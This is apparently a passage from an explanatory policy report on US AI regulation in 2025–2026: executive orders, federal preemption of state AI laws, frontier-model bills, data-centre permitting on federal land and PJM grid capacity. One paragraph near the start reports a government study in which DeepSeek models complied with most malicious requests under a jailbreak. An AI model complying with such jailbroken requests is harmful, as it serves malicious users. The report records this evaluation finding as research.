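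The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not bring back compulsory reports. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks that NIST published in January 2023. It also asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. That September, CAISI published a study of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

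### How a voluntary standard gains force

NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its AI framework, but others can attach consequences to ignoring it, including the government as a customer. Pentagon contracts already require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's standard for protecting it. A supplier that doesn't comply can lose its contract, and one that knowingly lies about complying may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

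A published standard can also matter in a negligence lawsuit. If someone injured by an AI system sues the company responsible for it, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and lawyers can use the standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Whether the company followed the standard does not decide the case, but a company that ignored it may have to explain why.

State legislatures can write a federal standard into their own laws. Texas did this in its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A company has a defence under the Act if it finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially following the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI. Because the Act refers to the latest version, federal officials can change what counts as a defence in Texas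 by editing the guidance.

Regulators can also make a standard compulsory where a statute allows it. Biden's order required officials to work towards making guidelines based on NIST's AI framework compulsory for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. That requirement ended with the repeal.

### The arguments over the order and its repeal

Supporters of Executive Order 14110 argued that officials could not prepare for dangers they didn't know about. A developer might discover that its unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no general law required it to tell the government. A report would have cost little compared with a training run large enough to require one, and only a handful of companies could afford such a run.

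Critics objected most strongly to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the national defence. They argued that if a president could use it to demand safety tests of a commercial chatbot, he could monitor any industry in the same way. The order's defenders could point to the broad wording of section 705 and to the military uses of AI. The order was repealed before any court decided whether the Act could be used this way.

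Many Republicans also disliked the parts of the order on discrimination and equity. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with the order's effects on frontier developers, who faced reporting duties that applied to few if any models and needed no permission to train or release them. The critics had a better argument that the rules could become stricter, since the Commerce Department could have lowered the reporting thresholds and a later administration could have tried to turn the reporting requirement into an approval requirement.

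Critics pointed out that the repeal ended the only compulsory source of this information. The August 2024 agreements covered two companies, both free to withdraw, and Google, Meta and xAI had not signed equivalent ones when Trump took office. By June 2026 Trump had signed his own order on frontier models with dangerous cyber capabilities, which suggests that his administration had come to share at least part of the concern.

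### The December 2025 order against state laws

With the federal order gone, the main AI safety laws were state laws, and the White House wanted Congress to override them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December.

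It told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that compel disclosures in ways that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The second category could cover frontier safety laws, because they work largely by requiring companies to disclose information.

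The order also used federal money to put pressure on states. States on the list would lose access to some of the money a federal broadband programme had left after paying for networks. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws while receiving the money. These conditions have to fit the statutes that created each programme, and the order applied the broadband penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

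Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI. These exceptions applied only to the draft law and did not stop the task force from suing over the same kinds of state law.

### Why an order cannot pre-empt state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can override state law explicitly, as it did in barring states from regulating airline prices and routes. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts that law with the task force, which has no such statute to rely on. Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, or that Congress meant federal law alone to govern a field. An agency's regulation can override state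 law too, but only if Congress authorized the agency to issue it. Courts cannot enforce an executive order against a state if the order only declares a policy against state regulation.

The task force can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution itself. The December order says, for example, that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

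The FTC tried a different argument on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC reasons that a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers is requiring the company to deceive people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's reply that the FTC has no authority to override state law. The FTC's argument also depends on whether a law against discrimination requires false answers. Judges would decide both questions, because a policy statement does not bind them.

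### What happened in court

The task force's first target was Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order named. The law required developers and users of AI for decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change its Grok model's output, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that the law itself required discrimination, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

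No judge ruled on these arguments. On 27 April the court approved an agreement between the parties that paused enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement law, due to take effect in January 2027. As of 10 November the pause also covered the new law, but the court had struck down neither law, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The lawsuit may have helped persuade Colorado to narrow its law, but it was not the only cause. Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it once. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the FTC's July proposal still singled out the original Colorado law, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

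xAI sued Minnesota in July over the state's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the main reasons were that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore leaves the ban's constitutionality largely undecided, and xAI has appealed.

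The White House may have had more effect on a bill in Utah, without going to court. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the president led the party that controlled Utah's legislature.

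### The state frontier laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but it explicitly counts fine-tuning and other later training. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they take account of national and international standards. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

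New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act less than two weeks after Trump's December order. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law.

These laws depend more on public disclosure than Biden's order did. Under his order, companies reported to the Commerce Department, which kept the reports confidential. California instead makes large developers publish their safety plans, so journalists, researchers and competitors can compare the plans with what the companies do. Neither California nor New York requires a licence to train a model. The executive order of December 2025 did not suspend any of these laws.

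### The bills in Congress

The White House sent Congress its outline for a national law on 20 March 2026. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), making them harder for a later president to abolish. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year override.

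The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and require independent audits and reports of safety incidents, with duties that vary by company size. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

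On 19 November, after Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could presumably keep its 72-hour deadline, but a 30-day state deadline would be too long. It will be harder to tell which law is more protective when one requires better audits and the other requires faster reports.

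At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, said conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and can drive services out of a state. His group claims that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Fiefia answered that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress in September for federal safety testing and incident reporting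 without overriding any state law, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's changes by the end of November and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill that let stronger state laws stand, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.

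## Permits and federal land for data centres, 2025 and 2026

Joe Biden and Donald Trump each signed an executive order in 2025 that offered federal land and quicker permits to speed up the building of AI data centres. Only Biden's order required developers to give something in return, including access for government testers to the models on the site. The value of either offer to a developer depends on how often data centres need federal land or a federal permit.

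### Which permits a data centre needs

Suppose the company with the one-gigawatt data centre buys farmland in Ohio, borrows from private banks and builds away from streams and wetlands. It needs zoning approval from local officials, and air permits from the state if it installs its own generators. It may not need any federal permit for the building.

It would also avoid the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) explains that the Act covers certain projects the federal government builds, funds or approves. The Act is purely procedural, so an agency can still approve a project that would cause environmental harm if it has properly studied that harm.

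If the access road filled in two acres of protected wetland, the company would need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. For small jobs the Corps has nationwide permits, which are standing approvals for a type of work, but the one for commercial developments covers the loss of only up to half an acre. Filling two acres would take an individual permit, which the Corps could grant only after a NEPA review. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act to cover only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters.

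Gas turbines on the site need permits under the Clean Air Act. States and counties issue most of these permits under federal standards, and NEPA does not apply to the permits. A large plant needs its permit before construction begins, and the authority can take up to a year to decide once the application is complete. xAI started running turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2024 without a permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

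Federal agencies can also delay a project indirectly. A new interstate gas pipeline needs FERC's approval and an environmental review, and a power line across federal land needs permission from the agency that manages the land.

### The three levels of environmental review

| Level | When an agency uses it | Typical time | Legal deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | This type of action normally has no significant effect | Days to a few months | None |
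| Environmental assessment | The agency is unsure whether the effect will be significant | Several months to about a year and a half | One year |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency expects a significant effect | Median 3.5 years, average 4.5 (2010 to 2018) | Two years |

The times for impact statements come from a 2020 count by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which predates the deadlines. Agencies can extend these deadlines. Since July 2025, applicants can also pay a fee for a faster review, limited to about six months for an assessment and a year for an impact statement.

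Most federal environmental reviews are short. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95 per cent were categorical exclusions and less than 1 per cent were impact statements. But a gigawatt data centre with its own power plant could need a full impact statement. A wait of several years would matter a great deal to its developer, because construction can be much quicker than that. xAI said it built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days.

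### The Seven County ruling

Lawsuits can make a review slower and longer, because an agency that leaves out a subject may have to defend the omission in court. The federal board that approves railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages for an 88-mile line in Utah, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). An appeals court still ruled against the board, partly because it had not sufficiently studied the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

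On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that judges owe agencies substantial deference under NEPA, and that the board did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time and place (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds two points that help developers: an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent, and a mistake in the review does not always suspend the approval while the agency corrects it. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Orrick, *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction*, 2025).

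After this ruling, the Corps could probably grant the Ohio company's wetland permit without studying a gas plant 100 miles away that would sell the company electricity. A gas plant on the same leased federal site as the data centre is harder to leave out of the review, because it is part of the project. The ruling doesn't help a developer blocked by a county zoning board.

### The two orders compared

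Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. Trump kept it in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The table compares the official texts of the two orders, both published in the Federal Register in 2025.

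| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy each look for at least three sites for frontier data centres | Interior and Energy offer sites; Defense leases land on bases |
| Timetable | Targets: start building by 1 January 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 | None for construction |
| Power | New clean power, matched to the data centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power duty; supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
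| Cost | The developer pays for reviews, grid work and the land at market value | Commerce launches financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security | Standards for protecting the site and the model weights | No equivalent; leases on bases are subject to security considerations |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models on the site | None |
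| Investors | Developers report who is investing, and limit the role of anyone officials object to on security grounds | None |
| Chips | Buy a share of American-made advanced chips, or plan to qualify them for use | None |
| Environmental review | One broad study of data centres in advance, then reviews of each site | New categorical exclusions; many federal loans and grants fall outside NEPA |
| Reach of faster permits | Federal sites | Federal and private land |

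A project qualifies under Trump's order if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so every data-centre project qualifies through its electricity demand. The $500 million threshold therefore matters only for supporting projects, such as power lines and chip factories, some of which use little electricity themselves.

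Under Trump's order, an agency is also presumed not to control a project if federal money covers less than half the cost. An agency could therefore lend $4.9 billion towards a $10 billion data centre without a NEPA review of the loan. NEPA itself exempts financial assistance where the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it, but the 50 per cent figure comes from the order, so opponents of a project could challenge it in court.

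Under the order, a federal permitting council can also put a qualifying project on a public dashboard with a schedule for each review, so that missed dates are visible. The order directs wildlife agencies to consider ten years of common construction work together when they check for harm to endangered species, instead of starting again with each project.

### The safety conditions that disappeared

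Biden's order would have used federal land to get safety commitments that the president had no general power to demand. A company that owned or operated a data centre on that land would have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute covering any model developed, run or stored there. Google, Meta and xAI, which had no such agreement at the time, would have had to sign one if they leased a site.

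The condition provided for research and evaluations but gave the institute no power to delay a release. The departments had to impose it only as far as their legal authority and the national interest allowed. A developer that disliked the terms could build on private land. If an investment firm owned the data centre and rented it to an AI company, the firm would have signed the agreement and then had to get its tenant to cooperate.

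The clean-power rule could plausibly slow construction by deterring developers, because new nuclear plants take many years to build and meeting demand at night with solar power takes a lot of storage. The model-testing rule is much less likely to deter them, since testing costs little compared with a gigawatt data centre. Trump could have dropped only the clean-power rule, but his order dropped both.

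No developer signed a lease on Biden's terms. On 24 July 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Energy Department named the first four sites to go forward, according to GAIN's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), a notice from one of the department's nuclear programmes. Trump's order doesn't stop the department from putting testing terms in its leases, but the department is no longer required to do so.

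### What has happened on Energy Department land

The four sites were Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department later added Portsmouth in Ohio, which became the largest project.

| Site | Planned data centre | Planned generation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 10,000 MW in March 2026; about 8,000 MW in October | Up to 10,000 MW, mostly gas | Construction expected to begin in 2026 |
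| Paducah | 1,800 MW | 2,000 MW of gas, plus batteries | Developer chosen July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | 1,000 MW | About 2,000 MW, gas first and nuclear later | Lease talks from July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Idaho | None announced | None announced | Applications closed November 2025 |

At Portsmouth, SoftBank's energy affiliate is working with the utility AEP Ohio on a project that includes $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for gas plants (AP, *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants*, 2026). Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026) reported that by October OpenAI was due to lease the data centre, which would take about five years to build.

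The investment firm Brookfield will develop Paducah, and NextEra Energy will build the power plant. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reported that Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the data centre when the Department of Energy announced the project. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), covers the investment, jobs and electricity but does not mention testing models.

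The agency in charge of the Savannah River site stressed that it had selected the contractor Amentum for negotiations and had not awarded it a lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. Any deal still depends on permits and on safety and security reviews.

The department received proposals for two plots at Oak Ridge, of 95 and 150 acres, then decided to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Its spokesman, who spoke to Pounds in August 2026 for *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, gave no other reason and did not rule out a data centre at Oak Ridge later.

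Idaho was the first site opened to applications, with about 44,000 acres identified, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told clients to expect a decision on 19 December 2025, but no public announcement of a winner is known. In a separate programme, the department left Idaho off its list of three possible hosts for new nuclear campuses on 2 December 2026, according to *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026).

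By early December 2026, the programme had large plans but no completed private data centre. This does not show that Trump's approach has failed, because even Biden's targets, which now look optimistic, allowed until the end of 2027 for full operation. But Paducah's completion date of 2031 is late for a policy meant to help win a race in AI.

### Whether federal permits are the main delay

The administration's case is strongest for projects that need an impact statement, or that depend on a pipeline or power line that needs one, because a single review can take longer than building the data centre. It is weaker for the industry as a whole, because a privately financed project on private land may not need a federal permit. There appears to be no official count of how many data centres need a federal permit, so nobody can say how much construction time the July order could save.

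Large developers usually name electricity as their main constraint. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that power was the biggest one. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in, for lack of power and finished buildings near a power supply. Permits can contribute to a power problem, but so can a shortage of turbines or a long wait for a grid connection.

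RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) estimated the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data centre at 31 candidate sites, most of them on Pentagon or Energy Department land. Nearly every site lacked enough existing generation, and the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as building the data centre, so free land alone would do little to get one built. The study did not measure how long permits took, so permitting could also be a cause of delay.

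Building on federal land can add a federal review. Leasing the land is a federal agency's decision, so NEPA applies to a data centre at Paducah, though it might not have applied to the same project on private land nearby. The new categorical exclusions would partly remove this added burden.

### Local moratoria and zoning refusals

Local governments can stop a project, usually by refusing to rezone the land or by passing a moratorium, a temporary ban on new approvals. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American data-centre projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those totals use the developers' announced values, and the delayed projects may still go ahead.

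A local refusal does not always stop a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and looked for another way to supply it. In Chandler, near Phoenix, former senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied for a data centre and warned officials that the federal government would soon override local decisions. The council rejected it 7 to 0 in December 2025, on the same day that Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The order proposed to leave most state rules on data centres in place.

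The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria, but Pounds notes that these do not apply inside the city, which has its own zoning rules. The moratoria should therefore not be credited with stopping the federal project there. The more than 40 local measures that voters passed in November 2026 may have a larger effect, but it is too early to know how many projects they will stop.

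Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, although whether it binds a private tenant there is less clear. This is part of the appeal of federal sites. The administration was using them partly to overcome growing local opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. State officials still have some control over these sites. Kentucky's utility regulator, for example, must approve the agreement to supply electricity to the Paducah site.

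### Objections to the federal sites

Residents near the sites worry about water, pollution and their electricity bills. Steffen cites an Ohio poll in which 75 per cent were opposed. Days before the Portsmouth announcement, a group of rural Ohioans filed a petition for a statewide vote on banning very large data centres. In a RAND exercise with 14 people from government and industry, opposition and lawsuits at a federally approved site grew into a crisis that threatened the project. The exercise does not show how likely such an escalation is.

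Portsmouth's 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants would emit about 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran at full output for a year, or around 2 per cent of what American power plants emit now. This estimate assumes they would generate about 81 million megawatt-hours and emit roughly 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Biden's clean-power condition would have ruled out this design unless the plants captured at least 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide.

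Portsmouth and Paducah are former uranium enrichment sites that the department is still cleaning up. It expects the work at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, including treatment of a large plume of contaminated groundwater. A new local group, Protect McCracken County, has raised questions about the plans to build there. The department replies that construction can go ahead during the cleanup, and that the projects will bring jobs and tax revenue to places that lost their main employer. At Paducah it expects about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones.

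The administration says companies will pay for their own power and send any surplus to the grid, which should lower electricity prices for everyone else. At Paducah, only 0.2 gigawatts would be left over with the gas plant and the data centre both at full load, enough for about 150,000 homes by WTOP News's rule of thumb. The batteries can store electricity for later but don't generate any, and the data centre may need to draw on the grid when a turbine is down for repairs.

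## Electricity for data centres, 2025 and 2026

The developers at Portsmouth and Paducah plan to build power plants alongside their data centres. A company building on private land more often asks the local utility for a grid connection, and the president does not control those connections as he does federal land.

| Who | What they decide | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| State governments and utility commissions | Retail service and prices, where power plants go, what kinds of plant to build | Very little |
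| FERC | Terms of interstate transmission and wholesale markets | Nominate its members |
| Regional grid operators | Regional studies, power auctions and daily operation, under rules FERC approves | Persuade them, or work through FERC |
| Energy Department | Emergency orders and proposals to FERC | Direct it |

PJM, the largest grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its region includes northern Virginia, where data centres are especially concentrated.

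A data centre that connects directly to a high-voltage line comes under both state and federal jurisdiction. It is a retail customer, and Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that FERC has affirmed the states' exclusive authority over retail sales. But the data centre also uses the interstate transmission system, which FERC regulates. The Energy Department argues that this gives FERC authority over the connection.

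Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the Energy Secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision, but FERC can reject the rule or adopt a different one. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the department can renew it.

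### From request to energization

Suppose the company with the one-gigawatt data centre in Ohio has its land and zoning approval. It first asks the local utility for service, giving the location, the maximum demand and a schedule for reaching it. It probably won't need the full gigawatt on the first day, because it will install the chips in stages.

The utility's engineers then model the grid with the new load added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, including when other equipment has failed. A load this size affects the wider network, so PJM studies it as well. The results depend on which other projects go ahead, and developers often ask several utilities about the same project. Engineers therefore spend time on data centres that nobody will build, and may have to redo their work when a project drops out.

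Next, the utility offers a contract that lists the necessary upgrades and who will pay for them. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved terms that require AEP Ohio's large new data centre customers to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's list of requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The size of the drop suggests that many of the lost projects were speculative, though some may have been real ones that went elsewhere.

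Construction can take longer than the studies. The site needs a substation and large transformers, which can take years to arrive, and perhaps a new transmission line that needs state approval. The utility energizes the connection only after testing the equipment, and demand then rises in steps.

None of these steps ensures that the region has enough power plants. New plants go through a separate PJM queue. In March 2026 FERC denied a request from PJM's independent market monitor to declare that PJM may refuse large loads it cannot reliably serve, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

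### The Energy Secretary's proposal and FERC's answer

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 403 to ask FERC to take charge of connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system. He wanted faster studies for customers that could cut their demand when asked or brought their own power, and he wanted large users to pay for all the grid upgrades they needed. He gave FERC until 30 April 2026 to act.

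In comments that November, PJM (2025) told FERC that a federal process was worth exploring further, but asked the commission to respect the outcome of PJM's talks with states and industry. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments in all. It acted on 18 June, seven weeks after Wright's deadline, and did not issue the rule he had asked for.

Instead, FERC sent each of the six grid operators it regulates a "show-cause" order, which requires the operator to defend its existing rules or change them. FERC gave the operators 60 days to do so, and 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. It asked for quicker studies, protection for other customers against the cost of upgrades, rules for data centres built beside power plants, services for customers that can reduce their demand, and a way to study new plants together with the large loads they would serve.

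The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). They also did not cover regions without a grid operator, including much of the Southeast, although the law firm White & Case notes that FERC kept Wright's proposal open for possible action there. Sorg and Paullin concluded that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash" (*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). One commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

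FERC said the six regions differ too much for a single rule. Avoiding a national rule probably also had a legal advantage, since states would likely have sued over one that took control of how their retail customers connect. But it meant more delay, because the operators still had to write new rules and FERC had to approve them. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* eleven days later may let a president replace commissioners who disappoint him, but their successors would face the same lawsuits from states over a national rule.

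### PJM's capacity auction

A power plant in PJM's region earns money by selling electricity, and it can also earn a capacity payment for promising to be available when PJM needs it, even if PJM never calls on it. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need in a future year and holds an auction to buy it. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays all the winners in an area the same price. PJM counts only the output it expects from a plant when the system is under the most strain, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output.

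PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds expected peak demand. For 2028/29 PJM wanted a margin of 20 per cent, which it calculates would limit shortages to about one day in ten years. The auction in July 2026 left it 6,831 megawatts short. PJM (2026) says the shortfall means running the system with smaller reserves and more risk, though not necessarily blackouts.

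Data centres account for much but not all of the shortage. According to Power Magazine, PJM expects peak demand to rise by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 of those coming from data centres. Plants with about 15 gigawatts of capacity have also closed since 2022. From 2025/26, PJM changed how it credits plants' capacity, so the table's first large jump in price partly reflects that change.

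After that jump, state governors pressed PJM to limit prices, and FERC approved a price cap and floor. All three auctions held under these limits have cleared at the cap. In April 2026 FERC extended the limits to give PJM time to redesign the market, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

The price cap in PJM's July auction probably reduced capacity for 2028/29 only slightly. PJM simulated the auction without the price limits, using the offers that sellers had actually made. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 more megawatts. Sellers might have offered more if they had expected a higher price. However, PJM held the auction only about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, and few companies could have planned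 and built a large gas plant in that time. A price cap normally worsens a shortage because it gives sellers less reason to build, so this one could reduce capacity more in later years if investors expect it to last.

### Why waiting can matter more than price

At the $325 price, capacity for a one-gigawatt data centre costs:

1,000 megawatts × $325 × 365 days = $118.6 million a year

PJM's formula gives a slightly lower figure, about $112 million, because in 2028/29 each megawatt of peak demand requires only 0.94 megawatts of accredited capacity. The electricity itself is a separate expense and would cost $438 million for a year at full load, assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour.

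These amounts are small compared with the cost of the building and its chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. A year of capacity, at $119 million, is less than 0.25 per cent of that total.

If the $35 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $19 million a day. Leaving it idle for a week would cost more than a full year of capacity. A company that knows its connection will be late can put off buying the chips, which may reduce the loss, but it would still fall behind competitors whose data centres are running. A developer might therefore pay several times the auction price to connect a year earlier, and an executive that wants to speed up AI would do more by shortening the wait than by lowering the price.

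The wait also slows AI development without making it more careful. FERC's job is to keep rates reasonable and the grid reliable, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly gets no better place in the queue than one that doesn't.

### Curtailment and the November filings

One way to connect a data centre sooner is to cut its power on the few days when the grid is short of electricity. EUCI's *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies* describes PJM's summer 2026 proposal to do this with new large loads that did not bring their own supply. A grid that is short for only a few hours a year could then serve more data centres without waiting for new plants.

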